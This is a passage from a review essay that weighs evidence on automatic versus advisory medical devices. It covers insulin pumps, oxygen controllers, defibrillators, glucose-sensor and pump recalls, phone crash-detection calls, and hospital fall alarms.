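*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a narrative review, describes a trial in 26 people on dialysis, with an average age of 68. These participants were closer to the frail patients whom other trials leave out. They used a fully automatic pump, which required no meal entries, for 20 days and their usual insulin for another 20 days. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the pump and 37.7% of the time with usual insulin, and low glucose was very rare in both periods. The only severe event of the automatic period happened while the algorithm was not running.

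But during the usual-treatment period the sensor was blinded, meaning it recorded glucose without showing the patient the readings. The trial therefore compared an automatic response with no alert. It is good evidence that such a pump can work in people with serious illness, but it provides almost no evidence on whether alerting them would have worked as well. Comparisons of this kind may also inflate some of the larger pooled results. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 percentage points, well above the 14 in the trial where everyone could use a sensor.

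### Better oxygen readings, similar survival

Too little or too much extra oxygen can harm a patient. A closed-loop device reads a pulse oximeter and adjusts the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes. Trials compare these devices with manual control, in which a nurse makes the same adjustment, often in response to an alarm. They therefore also compare automatic action with something like an advisory alert.

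Mól, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, reviewed 21 randomised studies of 1,577 adults. In the studies they could pool, automatic control increased the share of time patients spent in the target range by about 25 percentage points. It also seemed to reduce the work of adjusting oxygen. The effect on dangerously low oxygen was only about one percentage point, and Mól and colleagues had low certainty in it. At least ten of the studies tested each method for six hours or less, which is far too short to measure any effect on survival.

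Automatic oxygen control can keep patients in the best range for longer without clearly reducing the number of severe drops. In *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients*, a crossover trial, adults spent 96.5% of the time in the best range with automatic control and 89% with manual control, but the number of times their oxygen saturation fell below 88%, or below 85%, did not differ significantly. Nurses may already respond well to alarms for severe drops, so the main advantage of automatic control may be that it corrects small drifts that staff would treat as less urgent.

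Correcting small drifts can still help indirectly. In *Closed–loop oxygen control improves oxygenation in pediatric patients under high–flow nasal oxygen*, automatic control led to fewer manual adjustments and fewer alarms than manual control. Fewer alarms from one child leave nurses freer to respond to other patients, a benefit that a trial would miss if it measured only the treated child. However, automatic and manual control were each used for only two hours, so it is unclear whether the reduction in alarms would last.

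The largest trial to test whether such a device improves survival used automatic oxygen control in premature babies. Earlier trials had suggested that this might work. In the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants*, automatic control reduced the time babies spent below the target range of oxygen saturation by about 3 percentage points across 13 trials, and the time below 80% saturation by about 1 point across ten. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, then studied 1,082 infants born at 23 to 27 weeks of pregnancy, in 32 intensive care units in China and Europe. Half had automatic control in addition to routine manual care, and half had manual care alone.

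The main outcome was death or a serious complication of the bowel, lungs or eyes. It occurred in 39% of infants with automatic control and 41% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine percent of each group died. The researchers also recorded four serious software incidents, none of which seems to have harmed an infant, and recommend testing each algorithm before routine use.

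The trial found no evidence that steadier oxygen saves lives, but it also doesn't support the claim that automatic action is riskier. Hundreds of extremely fragile babies had a machine adjust their oxygen, a potentially harmful treatment, and they fared about as well as those whose oxygen only nurses adjusted. Franz and colleagues conclude that hospitals might consider long-term automatic control a safe way to reduce caregivers' workload. Some uncertainty remains because they stopped recruiting early. The confidence interval for the odds of a bad outcome with the machine runs from 35% lower to 24% higher. The babies also had intensive-care nurses nearby throughout, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if nobody supervised the machine.

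### Anaesthesia with an anaesthetist in the room

Closed-loop anaesthesia commonly uses electrodes on the forehead to record the brain's electrical activity. Software converts the recording into an index of how deeply unconscious the patient is, and a controller adjusts drugs such as propofol to keep the index near a target. *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* (Pasin et al., 2017) pooled 12 randomised trials with 1,284 patients. Automatic control kept the index in range about 15 percentage points more of the time than manual control, and patients woke a minute or two sooner.

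*Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten and colleagues, 2020) tested whether automatic control during surgery improves cognitive recovery. In this trial of 90 patients aged 60 or over, separate controllers managed anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation in one group, while anaesthetists managed all three by hand in the other. A week after surgery, the automatic group scored about one point higher on a 30-point test of thinking and memory. The trial was small and can't show which controller helped, but unlike the oxygen trial in premature babies, it suggests that steadier control might improve recovery.

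An anaesthetist was present in all these operations and could take over at once. The results therefore support automatic dosing under close supervision, which is much more expensive than using an unattended pump.

### What MADIT-RIT showed about acting too soon

The strongest evidence for automatic action comes from implanted defibrillators. MADIT-II, a 2002 trial, enrolled 1,232 people whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14% of those who received a defibrillator died, compared with 20% of those who did not. No trial has compared the device with one that waits for approval before giving a shock, because the patient would be unconscious within seconds.

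An implanted defibrillator measures the time between heartbeats through a wire in the heart. If the rate stays above a set limit for a set time, the device checks whether the rhythm is dangerous. If it classifies the rhythm as dangerous, it may first try to stop it with a short burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless, and then give a shock. The device may treat the patient unnecessarily when a harmless rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart drives the pulse above the limit, or when a broken wire produces electrical noise that looks like very fast beats. A shock to a conscious person is painful and frightening, and unneeded pacing can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm.

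In the MADIT-RIT trial, Moss and colleagues tested how readily these devices should act (*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, 2012). They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings and followed them for 1.4 years on average. All the patients were at high risk of a heart rhythm dangerous enough to require a defibrillator, but none had yet had such a rhythm.

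| Setting | When the device acted | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | At 170–199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds; at 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 34 of 514 (6.6%) |
| High rate | At 200 or more after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Long delay | At 170–199 after 60 seconds; at 200–249 after 12 seconds; at 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

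Inappropriate therapy means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that was not dangerous. Most of it was pacing. Raising the rate limit or lengthening the delay cut inappropriate therapy by about three quarters or more. Deaths also fell, and the reduction was statistically significant with the higher limit but narrowly missed significance with the longer delay.

The share of patients who received *appropriate* therapy also dropped, from 22% with the conventional setting to 9% and 6% with the other two. If all of that therapy had been necessary, withholding it should have led to more deaths, but it did not. Evidently many of the fast rhythms would have stopped by themselves within seconds. The conventional devices therefore treated many rhythms that were, in the terms used for alarms, true but non-actionable.

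It is less certain whether the unneeded therapy itself killed patients, because there were only 71 deaths and the trial was designed to measure inappropriate therapy, with deaths as a secondary outcome. Still, patients were assigned at random, so the sicker ones are unlikely to have been concentrated in one group. MADIT-RIT shows that designers can make an automatic device deliver much less unneeded therapy without human involvement, and that the threshold and delay may determine whether automatic action helps or harms. It doesn't show that a person should approve each shock, since all three groups had fully automatic devices.

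### A shock that the wearer can cancel

People who need protection from dangerous heart rhythms for only a few months, for instance while doctors wait to see whether the heart recovers, can wear a defibrillator in a vest. When the common type detects such a rhythm, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders that a shock is coming. A conscious wearer can prevent the shock by holding down two buttons. If nobody presses them, the vest gives the shock, usually within about a minute of detecting the rhythm.

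This veto window works unusually well because the wearer doesn't have to judge the heart rhythm. Pressing the buttons shows that the wearer is conscious, which the electrodes can't measure. A shock can usually wait while the wearer is conscious. In WEARIT-II, a registry of 2,000 wearers (Kutyifa and colleagues, 2015), 41 people had sustained dangerous rhythms, and only 22 of those people received a shock for one. Many of the others stayed awake and held off the shock until the rhythm ended. Ten wearers (0.5%) had an inappropriate shock.

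False alarms are more common than false shocks because the wearer can cancel the shock after most false alarms. The rate of false alarms depends on the device's design. In *A wearable cardioverter defibrillator with a low false alarm rate* (2022), Poole and colleagues tested a newer vest on 130 people who already had implanted defibrillators. They switched off the vest's alarms and shocks and recorded when it would have sounded, which is similar to the FDA's idea of shadow deployment. It would have given one false shock alarm per 1,333 days of wear. At that rate, about one wearer in 15 would get a false alarm over three months. The manufacturer sponsored the study. Other models may give many more false alarms.

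*Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin et al., 2018) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,302 people with a recent heart attack to a defibrillator vest or to ordinary care. Sudden death from an abnormal heart rhythm occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the others, which was not a significant difference. The vest must be worn to work, and only 12 of the 48 people in the vest group who died were wearing it at the time. Twenty participants received an appropriate shock and nine an inappropriate one, even though the vest has a button for cancelling shocks.

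The buttons, like the countdown on a fall-detecting watch, are little use to a wearer with dementia who doesn't understand the warning. Heavy sleepers and people with weak or arthritic hands may not press them in time. For these wearers, the vest is in effect fully automatic. A relative trying to help can also block a needed shock by pressing the buttons for someone who has collapsed, so the instructions tell bystanders not to press them.

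### What the successful devices have in common

Each of these devices controls one thing that a sensor can measure fairly well: glucose, blood oxygen, depth of anaesthesia or heart rhythm. Designers also know roughly how the body will respond. More insulin lowers glucose in all patients, though by different amounts. Nerve stimulators are less predictable, and Marks and colleagues recommend measuring the whole dose-response curve. In Parkinson's disease, for example, the brain signal may respond less and less as the current rises.

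The actions are also small or brief. An insulin pump can correct a five-minute dose at the next reading, and sugar can treat a patient whose glucose has fallen too far. An oxygen controller can reverse its last change within moments, and a nurse is close by if it doesn't. A defibrillator's shock can't be undone, but it lasts a fraction of a second, and a truly dangerous rhythm is usually fatal if left untreated. The shock is the only serious and irreversible action here that is clearly worth automating, and MADIT-RIT suggests that it needs a strict threshold.

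The success of insulin pumps is weak evidence that an automatic door lock in a care home would be safe, because the lock has few of these advantages. A bed sensor measures weight on a mattress, which is only loosely related to whether the resident is about to walk into traffic. There is no dose-response curve for predicting how a confused person will react to a door that won't open. The lock may also stay shut for hours if nobody notices.

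The people in the trials were also selected, and most had training and technical support. The trained person doesn't have to be the patient. *Should people with type 2 diabetes treated by multiple daily insulin injections* (Reznik, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) studied automatic pumps in people who could not manage several daily injections at home by themselves. Home health care services assisted them. A care home could try to provide similar help, but Galeano and colleagues note that long-term care staff often lack training in pumps and glucose sensors, so the home would have to train its night staff before it could expect results like those in the trials.

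## Incident and recall reports

Some failures appear only after a device is on sale, when far more people use it than in any trial. Manufacturers and regulators then publish recall notices and incident reports, often with an explanation of how a wrong reading could lead to an injury. In the recall of one glucose sensor, the expected danger was that people would believe a wrong reading and treat themselves incorrectly. In other cases, pumps stopped delivering insulin by mistake, phones called for help when skiers were not injured, and alarms failed to sound.

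### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

The FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus are glucose sensors made by the US company Abbott. They send readings to a phone or a handheld reader, which can also sound an alarm. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notes that the sensors are intended to replace blood tests for most treatment decisions.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of these sensors could give falsely low readings. The fault came from one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already expired or been worn. Abbott told customers in its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* that it had learned of the false lows from users' reports.

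By the time of the announcement, Abbott had received worldwide reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. By 7 January 2026, it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

Suppose a wearer's glucose is 200 mg/dl but the sensor shows 65. The low alarm sounds, and the wearer eats some sugar, as diabetes clinics teach patients to do. If the reading stays low, they may eat more and skip the insulin for their next meal. These steps would be right if the reading were accurate, but over many hours they can raise glucose enough to put the wearer in hospital. The FDA warns of this pattern of extra carbohydrate and skipped or delayed insulin.

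A person made every decision in this example, but had no information beyond the sensor's readings. Abbott advises wearers to do a blood test when a reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. That works only if they notice the mismatch. Tiredness and thirst from high glucose are easy to overlook. Some people who have had diabetes for many years no longer feel when their glucose is low, so feeling well doesn't give them a reason to doubt a low reading.

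The FDA and Abbott describe how the fault could injure someone, but they haven't published what each injured person did. Wrong decisions by wearers probably caused many of the injuries, but without those accounts this is unproven. Even so, the recall casts serious doubt on the idea that an advisory system is safe because a person makes the decisions.

### The same error with an automatic pump

Some of the recalled sensors were controlling insulin pumps. According to the Luxembourg Health Directorate's *Safety notice*, wearers used the affected batches with either Abbott's phone app or CamAPS FX, the app that adjusts insulin in one automatic pump system. Abbott's *Avis de sécurité urgent* (2025), a letter to French clinicians, also mentions this system, but the only danger it describes is people making wrong decisions.

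The FDA's notice also doesn't mention that a pump may respond automatically to a false low reading. Its only specific advice for people whose sensor is connected to an insulin device is to check the device's manual for how to find the sensor's serial number.

According to *Capteur*, a French guide for CamAPS FX users, the app calculates a new insulin dose every 8 to 12 minutes. If the sensor reads too low, the app reduces or stops the insulin, which can lead to high glucose and a build-up of ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis. The guide advises users who suspect the sensor to do a finger-prick test and, if the sensor is wrong, to switch off automatic mode so that the pump returns to its programmed rate. They can't recalibrate a Libre 3 sensor, so they have to replace it.

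The size of the error partly determines whether the pump or the person does more damage. Under the guide, a sensor is wrong if it differs from the finger-prick test by more than 54 mg/dl while glucose is stable. If a sensor reads 54 mg/dl too low and the pump's target is 110, true glucose would be about 164 by the earlier reasoning about biased sensors, which is still in the usual target range. A person using the same sensor might do worse, because the pump can only withhold insulin in response to a low reading, but a person can also eat sugar.

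A larger sensor error is more dangerous with a pump than with injections. If the reading is stuck near 50, the pump may give no insulin, and pump users, unlike most people who inject, normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies. The low alarm may also prompt the user to eat sugar while the pump is withholding insulin, which would raise their glucose further.

Falsely high readings strengthen the case against automatic action. In September 2024 the FDA announced a recall of some Libre 3 sensors with this fault, and the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) reported two injuries. An automatic pump connected to such a sensor could give extra insulin while its wearer slept, whereas someone who injects insulin would not take another dose until they woke up.

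People using a closed loop came to harm in a French trial of a different system, TouchCare. The trial had enrolled 166 adults and children to confirm that the system was safe and effective. The French medicines regulator, ANSM, stopped the trial in January 2026 and suspended sales of the sensor. ANSM had received 110 incident reports from the trial, 37 of which concerned sensor readings that disagreed with finger-prick tests. They included six cases of glucose below 60 mg/dl, one of them with a coma, and five above 250 mg/dl.

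In two of the TouchCare incidents, the pump kept injecting insulin despite very low glucose values, so ANSM doubted that the sensor and pump worked together properly. ANSM allowed patients to keep using the pumps without the closed loop. It did not establish that an automatic dose caused the coma, and a false reading could also have led a patient to take too much insulin for a meal.

### Pumps that stopped insulin by mistake

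Tandem Diabetes Care, a US company, makes pumps that adjust insulin automatically. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of some of Tandem's Mobi pumps because they could wrongly detect a blockage in the flow of insulin. When this happens, the pump sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's notice.

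When a pump stops insulin delivery in error, the harm depends on how quickly the user responds. A user who is awake can soon restart the pump, but one who sleeps through the alarm may go without insulin for hours. Users may also respond more slowly after repeated false alarms.

This recall qualifies the earlier argument that a pump can safely pause insulin by itself. A pause for predicted low glucose, like those in the AIDE-T1D trial, ends automatically once the danger has passed. A pause that lasts until someone responds is much riskier, even though both begin the same way.

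Stopping the pump also does fairly little good when the blockage is real, because the insulin isn't reaching the wearer anyway. It does prevent pressure from building up and releasing a surge of insulin when the blockage clears, but the alarm is more important, since a person usually has to replace the tubing. A pump that sounded the alarm and cautiously tried again after a few minutes might do less harm when there was no blockage.

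Two other Tandem faults started in the parts that alert the user. In some t:slim X2 pumps, a speaker fault could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery and cut the connection to the glucose sensor. In 2025 the FDA published the company's figures of 700 confirmed adverse events, 59 reported injuries and no deaths. In the Mobi pump, software checks the current through a motor that vibrates during alarms. The FDA warned that the software could wrongly detect a motor fault and stop insulin delivery. MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries from that problem.

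When an insulin pump can't sound an alarm, delivering insulin at a preset rate and sending a warning to the user's phone would probably be a better fallback than stopping. Stopping protects the user from a later fault that the pump couldn't warn them about, but that fault may never happen, and losing all insulin is certain to harm someone with type 1 diabetes.

These three faults count against automatic responses in general, because each pump interrupted a treatment on the basis of a sensor reading without anyone's approval. They are not clear evidence against automatic dosing in particular, because a pump that leaves every dosing decision to its wearer also has to check for blockages and broken parts, and it could stop by mistake in the same way.

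Faults in the dosing software itself are closer to what critics of automatic action fear. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a fault that occurred after the pump lost contact with its glucose sensor. If glucose was above 255 mg/dl at the start or end of the gap, the software filled in the missing readings incorrectly. The controller could then incorrectly calculate whether glucose was rising or falling and give too much or too little insulin.

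Tandem began phoning customers the day after it started that recall and told them to turn off automatic control. This was feasible because the recall covered only 85 pumps. A later defect, which could trigger an unexpected automatic dose, affected 122,958 pumps, according to RegDataLab (2025), a database of regulatory records. The FDA put the later recall in a less serious class, but the difference in numbers is still a good reason to release new dosing software to a few users first.

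### Why injury counts can't rank the two designs

The injury totals, 1,248 from pumps that wrongly stopped and 860 from sensors that many wearers read for themselves, don't show which design is riskier. That comparison also requires the number of people who used each device and for how long. For example, 1,000 injuries among a million users is a lower rate than 100 among 10,000.

Larger totals have the same problem. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) found 1.62 million adverse events for glucose monitors and 1.11 million for insulin pumps in US records from 2012 to 2021. Recalls covered 5.25 million monitors and 2.45 million pumps. That is 0.31 events per recalled monitor and 0.45 per recalled pump, which seems to favour the monitors.

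That division is meaningless, though. Many of the events involved products that were never recalled, and an event can be anything from a malfunction to a death. For about half the decade, no pump on the US market fully adjusted its background insulin automatically. Zhou and colleagues warn that the number of reports and the limited information in the databases can't establish root causes.

Reporting is also uneven. Only 57 of the 736 severe events that Abbott first announced for the Libre 3 came from the United States, although about 3 million of the sensors had gone there. Other countries may have received more of the faulty sensors, or their patients and clinicians may report problems more often. The total rose to 860 in about six weeks, while wearers were replacing the sensors. Publicity may have prompted people to report older injuries.

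The TouchCare trial allows a rough check because the number of patients is known. It produced 37 reports of wrong readings among 166 people, whereas the manufacturer's safety report for 2024 listed only four cases of high glucose linked to the sensor worldwide. ANSM concluded that the trial's rate of severe incidents was unacceptable. But ordinary users may also have had many problems they never reported to the manufacturer, since someone who has trouble with a sensor may simply replace it.

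Manufacturers also affect the counts. ANSM found that the company running the TouchCare trial had classed some events as not reportable, and pointed out that a coma or hospital stay after a malfunction is clearly reportable. EconoTimes' *Beta Bionics Faces Investor Suit as FDA Details Complaint-Handling Gaps* (2026) reports similar concerns about Beta Bionics, which makes an automatic insulin pump. In that case, the FDA cited 107 reports of serious injuries related to low glucose.

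Even a complete count would leave the cause of many injuries uncertain. People with diabetes can have dangerously high or low glucose while all their devices are working, for example because of an infection or a missed meal. Investigators also may not be able to test the sensor, since recall notices often tell wearers to discard it.

Despite these problems, the reports are still useful for learning how a failure happens. A single well-documented case can show that a pump may stop insulin because of a faulty speaker, and engineers can then look for the same weakness in other pumps. But nobody files an incident report when a pump prevents low glucose at night or a nurse ignores an inaccurate reading. Trials are much better evidence for a comparison that counts both harm prevented and harm done.

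### Phones and watches that call for help

Since 2022, newer iPhones and Apple Watches have been designed to detect car crashes as well as falls. If the user doesn't respond to a warning, the device calls the emergency services, by default after about 20 seconds. Skiers soon found that a hard fall or sudden stop could set off the warning. A skier with a phone under a thick jacket may not hear it, or may not get their gloves off in time to respond.

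The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic crash calls from skiers' devices during one weekend in December 2022, none of which involved an emergency. The New York Times reported another 185 such calls to the same centre between 13 and 22 January 2023. In Japan, a fire department in the ski region of Nagano counted 134 false calls, mostly from crash detection, among 919 emergency calls over about five weeks that winter.

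The call is an automatic response for the skier but an advisory alert for the dispatcher, who can call back, listen for voices or ask the ski patrol to look. This human check makes an automatic call far less dangerous than an automatic dose. However, it also means that dispatchers have to handle the false alarms, which may delay help for someone else, such as a caller with a real heart attack. The head of the Summit County centre worried that the calls would make dispatchers less sensitive to real emergencies.

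Automatic calls have also helped people who couldn't easily get help themselves. In 2019 a 67-year-old Norwegian man fell in his bathroom at night and broke bones in his face. His watch called the emergency services, and police found him on the floor. In December 2022 a car carrying two people fell about 90 metres into a canyon near Los Angeles, where there was no mobile coverage. An iPhone detected the crash and sent for help by satellite, and a helicopter crew rescued them both.

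These rescues show that an automatic call can bring help to an unconscious person, which an advisory alert to the wearer alone could not have done. They don't show how many false calls there are for each life saved, because dispatchers count calls and journalists mainly write about dramatic rescues. Apple changed the detection software during the ski season. That was probably a better remedy than a longer countdown, which would make little difference to a skier who never notices the warning.

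### Alarms that people missed or never heard

Advisory systems have also been linked to deaths. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) cites 566 alarm-related patient deaths reported by the FDA from January 2005 to June 2010. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, included the figure in a 2013 alert on alarm safety. Its own records contained 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to mid-2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function.

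The FDA figure averages about 103 deaths a year and the Joint Commission's about 23. The difference probably has more to do with reporting than with safety. Manufacturers and hospitals are legally required to tell the FDA about deaths that a device may have caused, while hospitals mostly report to the Joint Commission voluntarily. The true number could well be higher than either figure.

Alarm-related deaths can have causes other than alarm fatigue. The factors the Joint Commission identified in its 98 events included alarms that staff had wrongly turned off (36 events), a missing or inadequate alarm system (30), alarms that people couldn't hear everywhere they needed to (25), and wrong settings (21). Several factors could contribute to one event. Fatigue may explain why a nurse turns an alarm off, but it doesn't explain why an alarm is inaudible.

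Experiments can measure missed alarms more directly, but they can also mislead. Shanmugham and colleagues had 30 nurses and nursing assistants respond to alarms on a simulated ward. Participants dealt with 69% of the 18 alarms under the default settings and 87% of the 11 alarms under settings adjusted to the patient. But the same eight alarms needed action under both settings. Since 69% of 18 is about 12, participants under the default settings could have dealt with all eight and ignored only alarms that needed no action.

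Making staff more attentive to alarms does not help when a device fails to sound one. Fédération des diabétiques' *ANSM : avis de sécurité concernant les applications FreeStyle LibreLink* warned French patients about a fault in Abbott's glucose apps on phones running Android 13. The apps could lose the sensor's signal for prolonged periods, and users then received no alarm for low or high glucose. In 2025 Dexcom, another maker of glucose sensors, recalled handheld receivers because a speaker fault could stop them from sounding alerts.

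For someone asleep, a silent receiver is much the same as no monitor, except that they may have taken more insulin before bed because they trusted it to wake them. An automatic pump that still received the readings could reduce the insulin without waking anyone. If the signal itself is lost, the pump has no readings either, and the wearer's safety depends on its fallback mode. Testing the alarm before bed can reveal a broken speaker but not a connection that will fail during the night.

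## Trials of fall alerts for older people

Even an alarm that works and reaches a nurse is useful only if the nurse can act in time. Hospitals have tested this with purely advisory alarms that warn staff when an older patient is getting up and might fall. In 11 randomised trials, these alarms made little or no difference to the number of falls. When researchers in Melbourne removed alarms from wards that used many of them, falls did not clearly increase.

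### How fall alarms work

Most fall alarms use a pressure pad that alerts staff when the patient's weight leaves the bed or chair. The system usually waits a few seconds so that a patient who only shifts position doesn't set it off. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Cortés, Piñeros and colleagues, 2021) lists delays of two, four and five seconds for the bed pads in three hospital trials. Wearable sensors measure how the body moves and turns, and software looks for movements that suggest the patient is about to stand. Other systems monitor the bed with infrared beams, cameras or lasers.

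All of these devices detect a patient getting up, which is usually harmless. To prevent a fall, a nurse has to reach the patient before they lose their balance. Brusco, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021) measured false alarms and response times in Australian hospitals. Staff took 65 seconds on average to respond when no nurse was already in the room, according to *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). If the pad's alarm is also delayed by five seconds, the nurse arrives about 70 seconds after the patient leaves the bed. A frail patient walking at half a metre a second could cover 35 metres in that time.

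Vass, Sahota and colleagues (2009), in *REFINE (Reducing Falls in In-patient Elderly)*, note that more than half of falls among older hospital patients happen at the bedside, for instance on the way to the toilet, and that usually nobody sees them.

### Three large hospital trials

Shorr and colleagues (2012) encouraged nurses to use ordinary bed alarms. In *REFINE (REducing Falls in In-patieNt Elderly)*, Sahota, Drummond and colleagues (2013) linked bed and chair pads to pagers. The AmbIGeM trial, published in 2021, used a wearable sensor. The table gives the fall rate with alerts divided by the rate without them, so a value below 1 means fewer falls with alerts. For the bed alarms, the ratio instead compares how much the fall rate changed in each group.

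| Trial | Patients | Fall rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorr and colleagues, bed alarms | 27,672 | 1.09 | 0.85 to 1.53 |
| Sahota and colleagues, pads with pagers | 1,839 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 1.22 |
| AmbIGeM, wearable sensor | 3,240 | 1.41 | 0.85 to 2.34 |

All three intervals include 1, so none of the trials found a clear effect in either direction.

Shorr and colleagues studied 16 nursing units of one hospital in Memphis for 18 months. They paired units with similar fall rates and, in one randomly chosen unit of each pair, gave the staff training and technical support in using the alarms. The other units had alarms but no encouragement to use them. Staff used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days in the encouraged units and on about two in the others. The two groups did not differ in falls, injuries or the use of physical restraints.

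GeriPal's *Bed alarms in hospitalized patients*, a geriatrician's commentary, argues that this result almost certainly rules out any meaningful benefit from the alarms as the hospital used them. That claim is too strong, because even the units encouraged to use alarms did so on only 6.4% of patient-days. If the patients with alarms were three times as likely to fall as the others, they would account for about 17% of falls, and an alarm that prevented half of their falls would lower the unit's total by less than 9%. The trial could easily have missed a reduction that small. Although it is good evidence that encouraging nurses to use more alarms does little for a hospital's fall rate, it is weak evidence about what an alarm does for the patient who has one.

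Sahota and colleagues provide a better test of the alarm itself, because they randomly assigned individual patients on three wards in Nottingham to have the pads or not. The patients' average age was almost 85, and about two thirds had test scores that suggested cognitive impairment. There were 85 bedside falls among patients with pads and 83 among those without. The rate was lower with pads only because that group spent more days in hospital. Minor injuries were more common with pads (24 against 16), though this could be due to chance.

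The trial was large enough to detect a 35% reduction in falls, but could have missed a smaller one. Sahota and colleagues based the 35% partly on their own pilot study, which compared a year without the pads to a year with them on a single ward. They suggest they may have underestimated how much leadership, commitment and communication matter when a hospital extends a project beyond one ward.

AmbIGeM was meant to warn staff earlier. Patients aged 65 or over on three Australian wards wore a motion sensor, and software sent an alert to staff's mobile devices when it detected a risky movement. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the system and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Researchers can then compare each ward with itself before the switch and with wards that have not yet switched, which helps them separate the system's effect from other changes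 over time, such as a winter with more infections. With only three wards, however, a change on one of them can easily distort the result.

The sensors also gave valid readings for only 49% of the typical patient's time in the study. Karnon and Pham, who studied the system's costs, note that injurious falls did decrease on the wards for geriatric evaluation and management. But this finding came from a post hoc (unplanned) analysis. In such analyses, a group often appears to benefit just by chance, so the result justifies another trial on similar wards but not yet buying the system.

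### What the trials show together

Haines, Stephen and colleagues, in *Systematic review and Meta-analysis of Mobilization Alarms to Prevent Falls in Hospitals*, combined 56 studies, 11 of them randomised trials. In those trials, the fall rate was 7% lower with alarms (ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.04), but the difference could be chance. The rate of falls with injury was the same with and without alarms (ratio 1.00, interval 0.87 to 1.16). A patient's odds of falling at least once were slightly higher with alarms, but this difference could also be chance.

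Alarms prevented an estimated 0.20 falls per 1,000 bed days, or about two falls a year on a full 28-bed ward (about 10,200 bed days). The interval around this estimate runs from about 11 fewer falls a year to seven more. Alarms may therefore prevent a few falls, but a large benefit is unlikely, and there is no sign that they prevent injuries.

The larger analysis by Haines and colleagues is more reliable than an older one by Cortés and colleagues, who pooled three trials of bed and chair sensors and found that patients with sensors were 20% more likely to fall (interval 4% to 37%). Most of the patients in the older analysis came from the Memphis trial, which assigned whole units to a group. Patients on the same unit share nurses, floors and routines, so they are not independent. Cortés and colleagues describe no adjustment for this, so their interval is probably too narrow. They also counted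 the patients who fell in each group without allowing for differences between the units before the trial began.

The other 45 studies in that analysis were not randomised, and they reported much better results. AONL's *Smart socks reduce falls* describes a typical example, in which a hospital gave 569 high-risk patients socks with pressure sensors that detect an attempt to stand. The fall rate was four per 1,000 patient-days before the socks and zero among the patients who wore them. Nurses reached the patients in a median of 24 seconds, so the socks may have helped. But staff who know their hospital is testing a new device may also pay closer attention to the patients wearing it.

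Haines and colleagues found that prospective registration was the best protection against overoptimistic results. To register a study, researchers publicly record their plans before they collect data, which makes it harder to change the main outcome later or leave a disappointing result unpublished. Haines and colleagues suggest that hospitals may use so many alarms partly because of the unrandomised studies.

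Other ways of preventing falls have better support. *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in hospitals* (McLennan, Dyer and Kwok, 2026), a review for the research network Cochrane, covers 55 trials with 104,474 participants. It concludes that education tailored to patients, families or staff probably lowers the fall rate, by about 27% in the pooled trials. Changes to how a hospital organises care probably lower it too. The review's conclusions do not include alarms among the measures that probably work. According to Pu and colleagues, alarms account for about 11% of the resources that Australian hospitals spend on preventing falls. Some of those resources would probably do more good if hospitals spent them on education.

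### What happened when hospitals removed alarms

Pu and colleagues tested whether patients are safe when a hospital that already uses alarms reduces or removes them. The trial covered 18 wards in Melbourne over ten months and 157,037 bed days. The researchers chose wards where more than 3% of patients had alarms. Nine pairs of wards switched at randomly chosen times, with one ward in each pair assigned to use fewer alarms and the other to use none. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (Haines, Botti and colleagues, 2021), the trial's protocol, describes this as a stepped wedge in reverse, because every ward starts with the alarms and loses them later. With this design, few patients are without alarms in the first months, and the researchers can stop the trial if falls increase.

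The trial tested whether the change was non-inferior, meaning no worse than current practice by more than an agreed margin. Managers and clinicians from the hospitals decided that alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed days to justify the cost, staff time and disturbance to patients. On a full 30-bed ward, that is about 22 falls a year. Hospitals that worry more about falls could reasonably choose a smaller margin.

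| Change in alarm use | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed days | Upper limit | Within the margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 | Yes, just |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 | Not shown |

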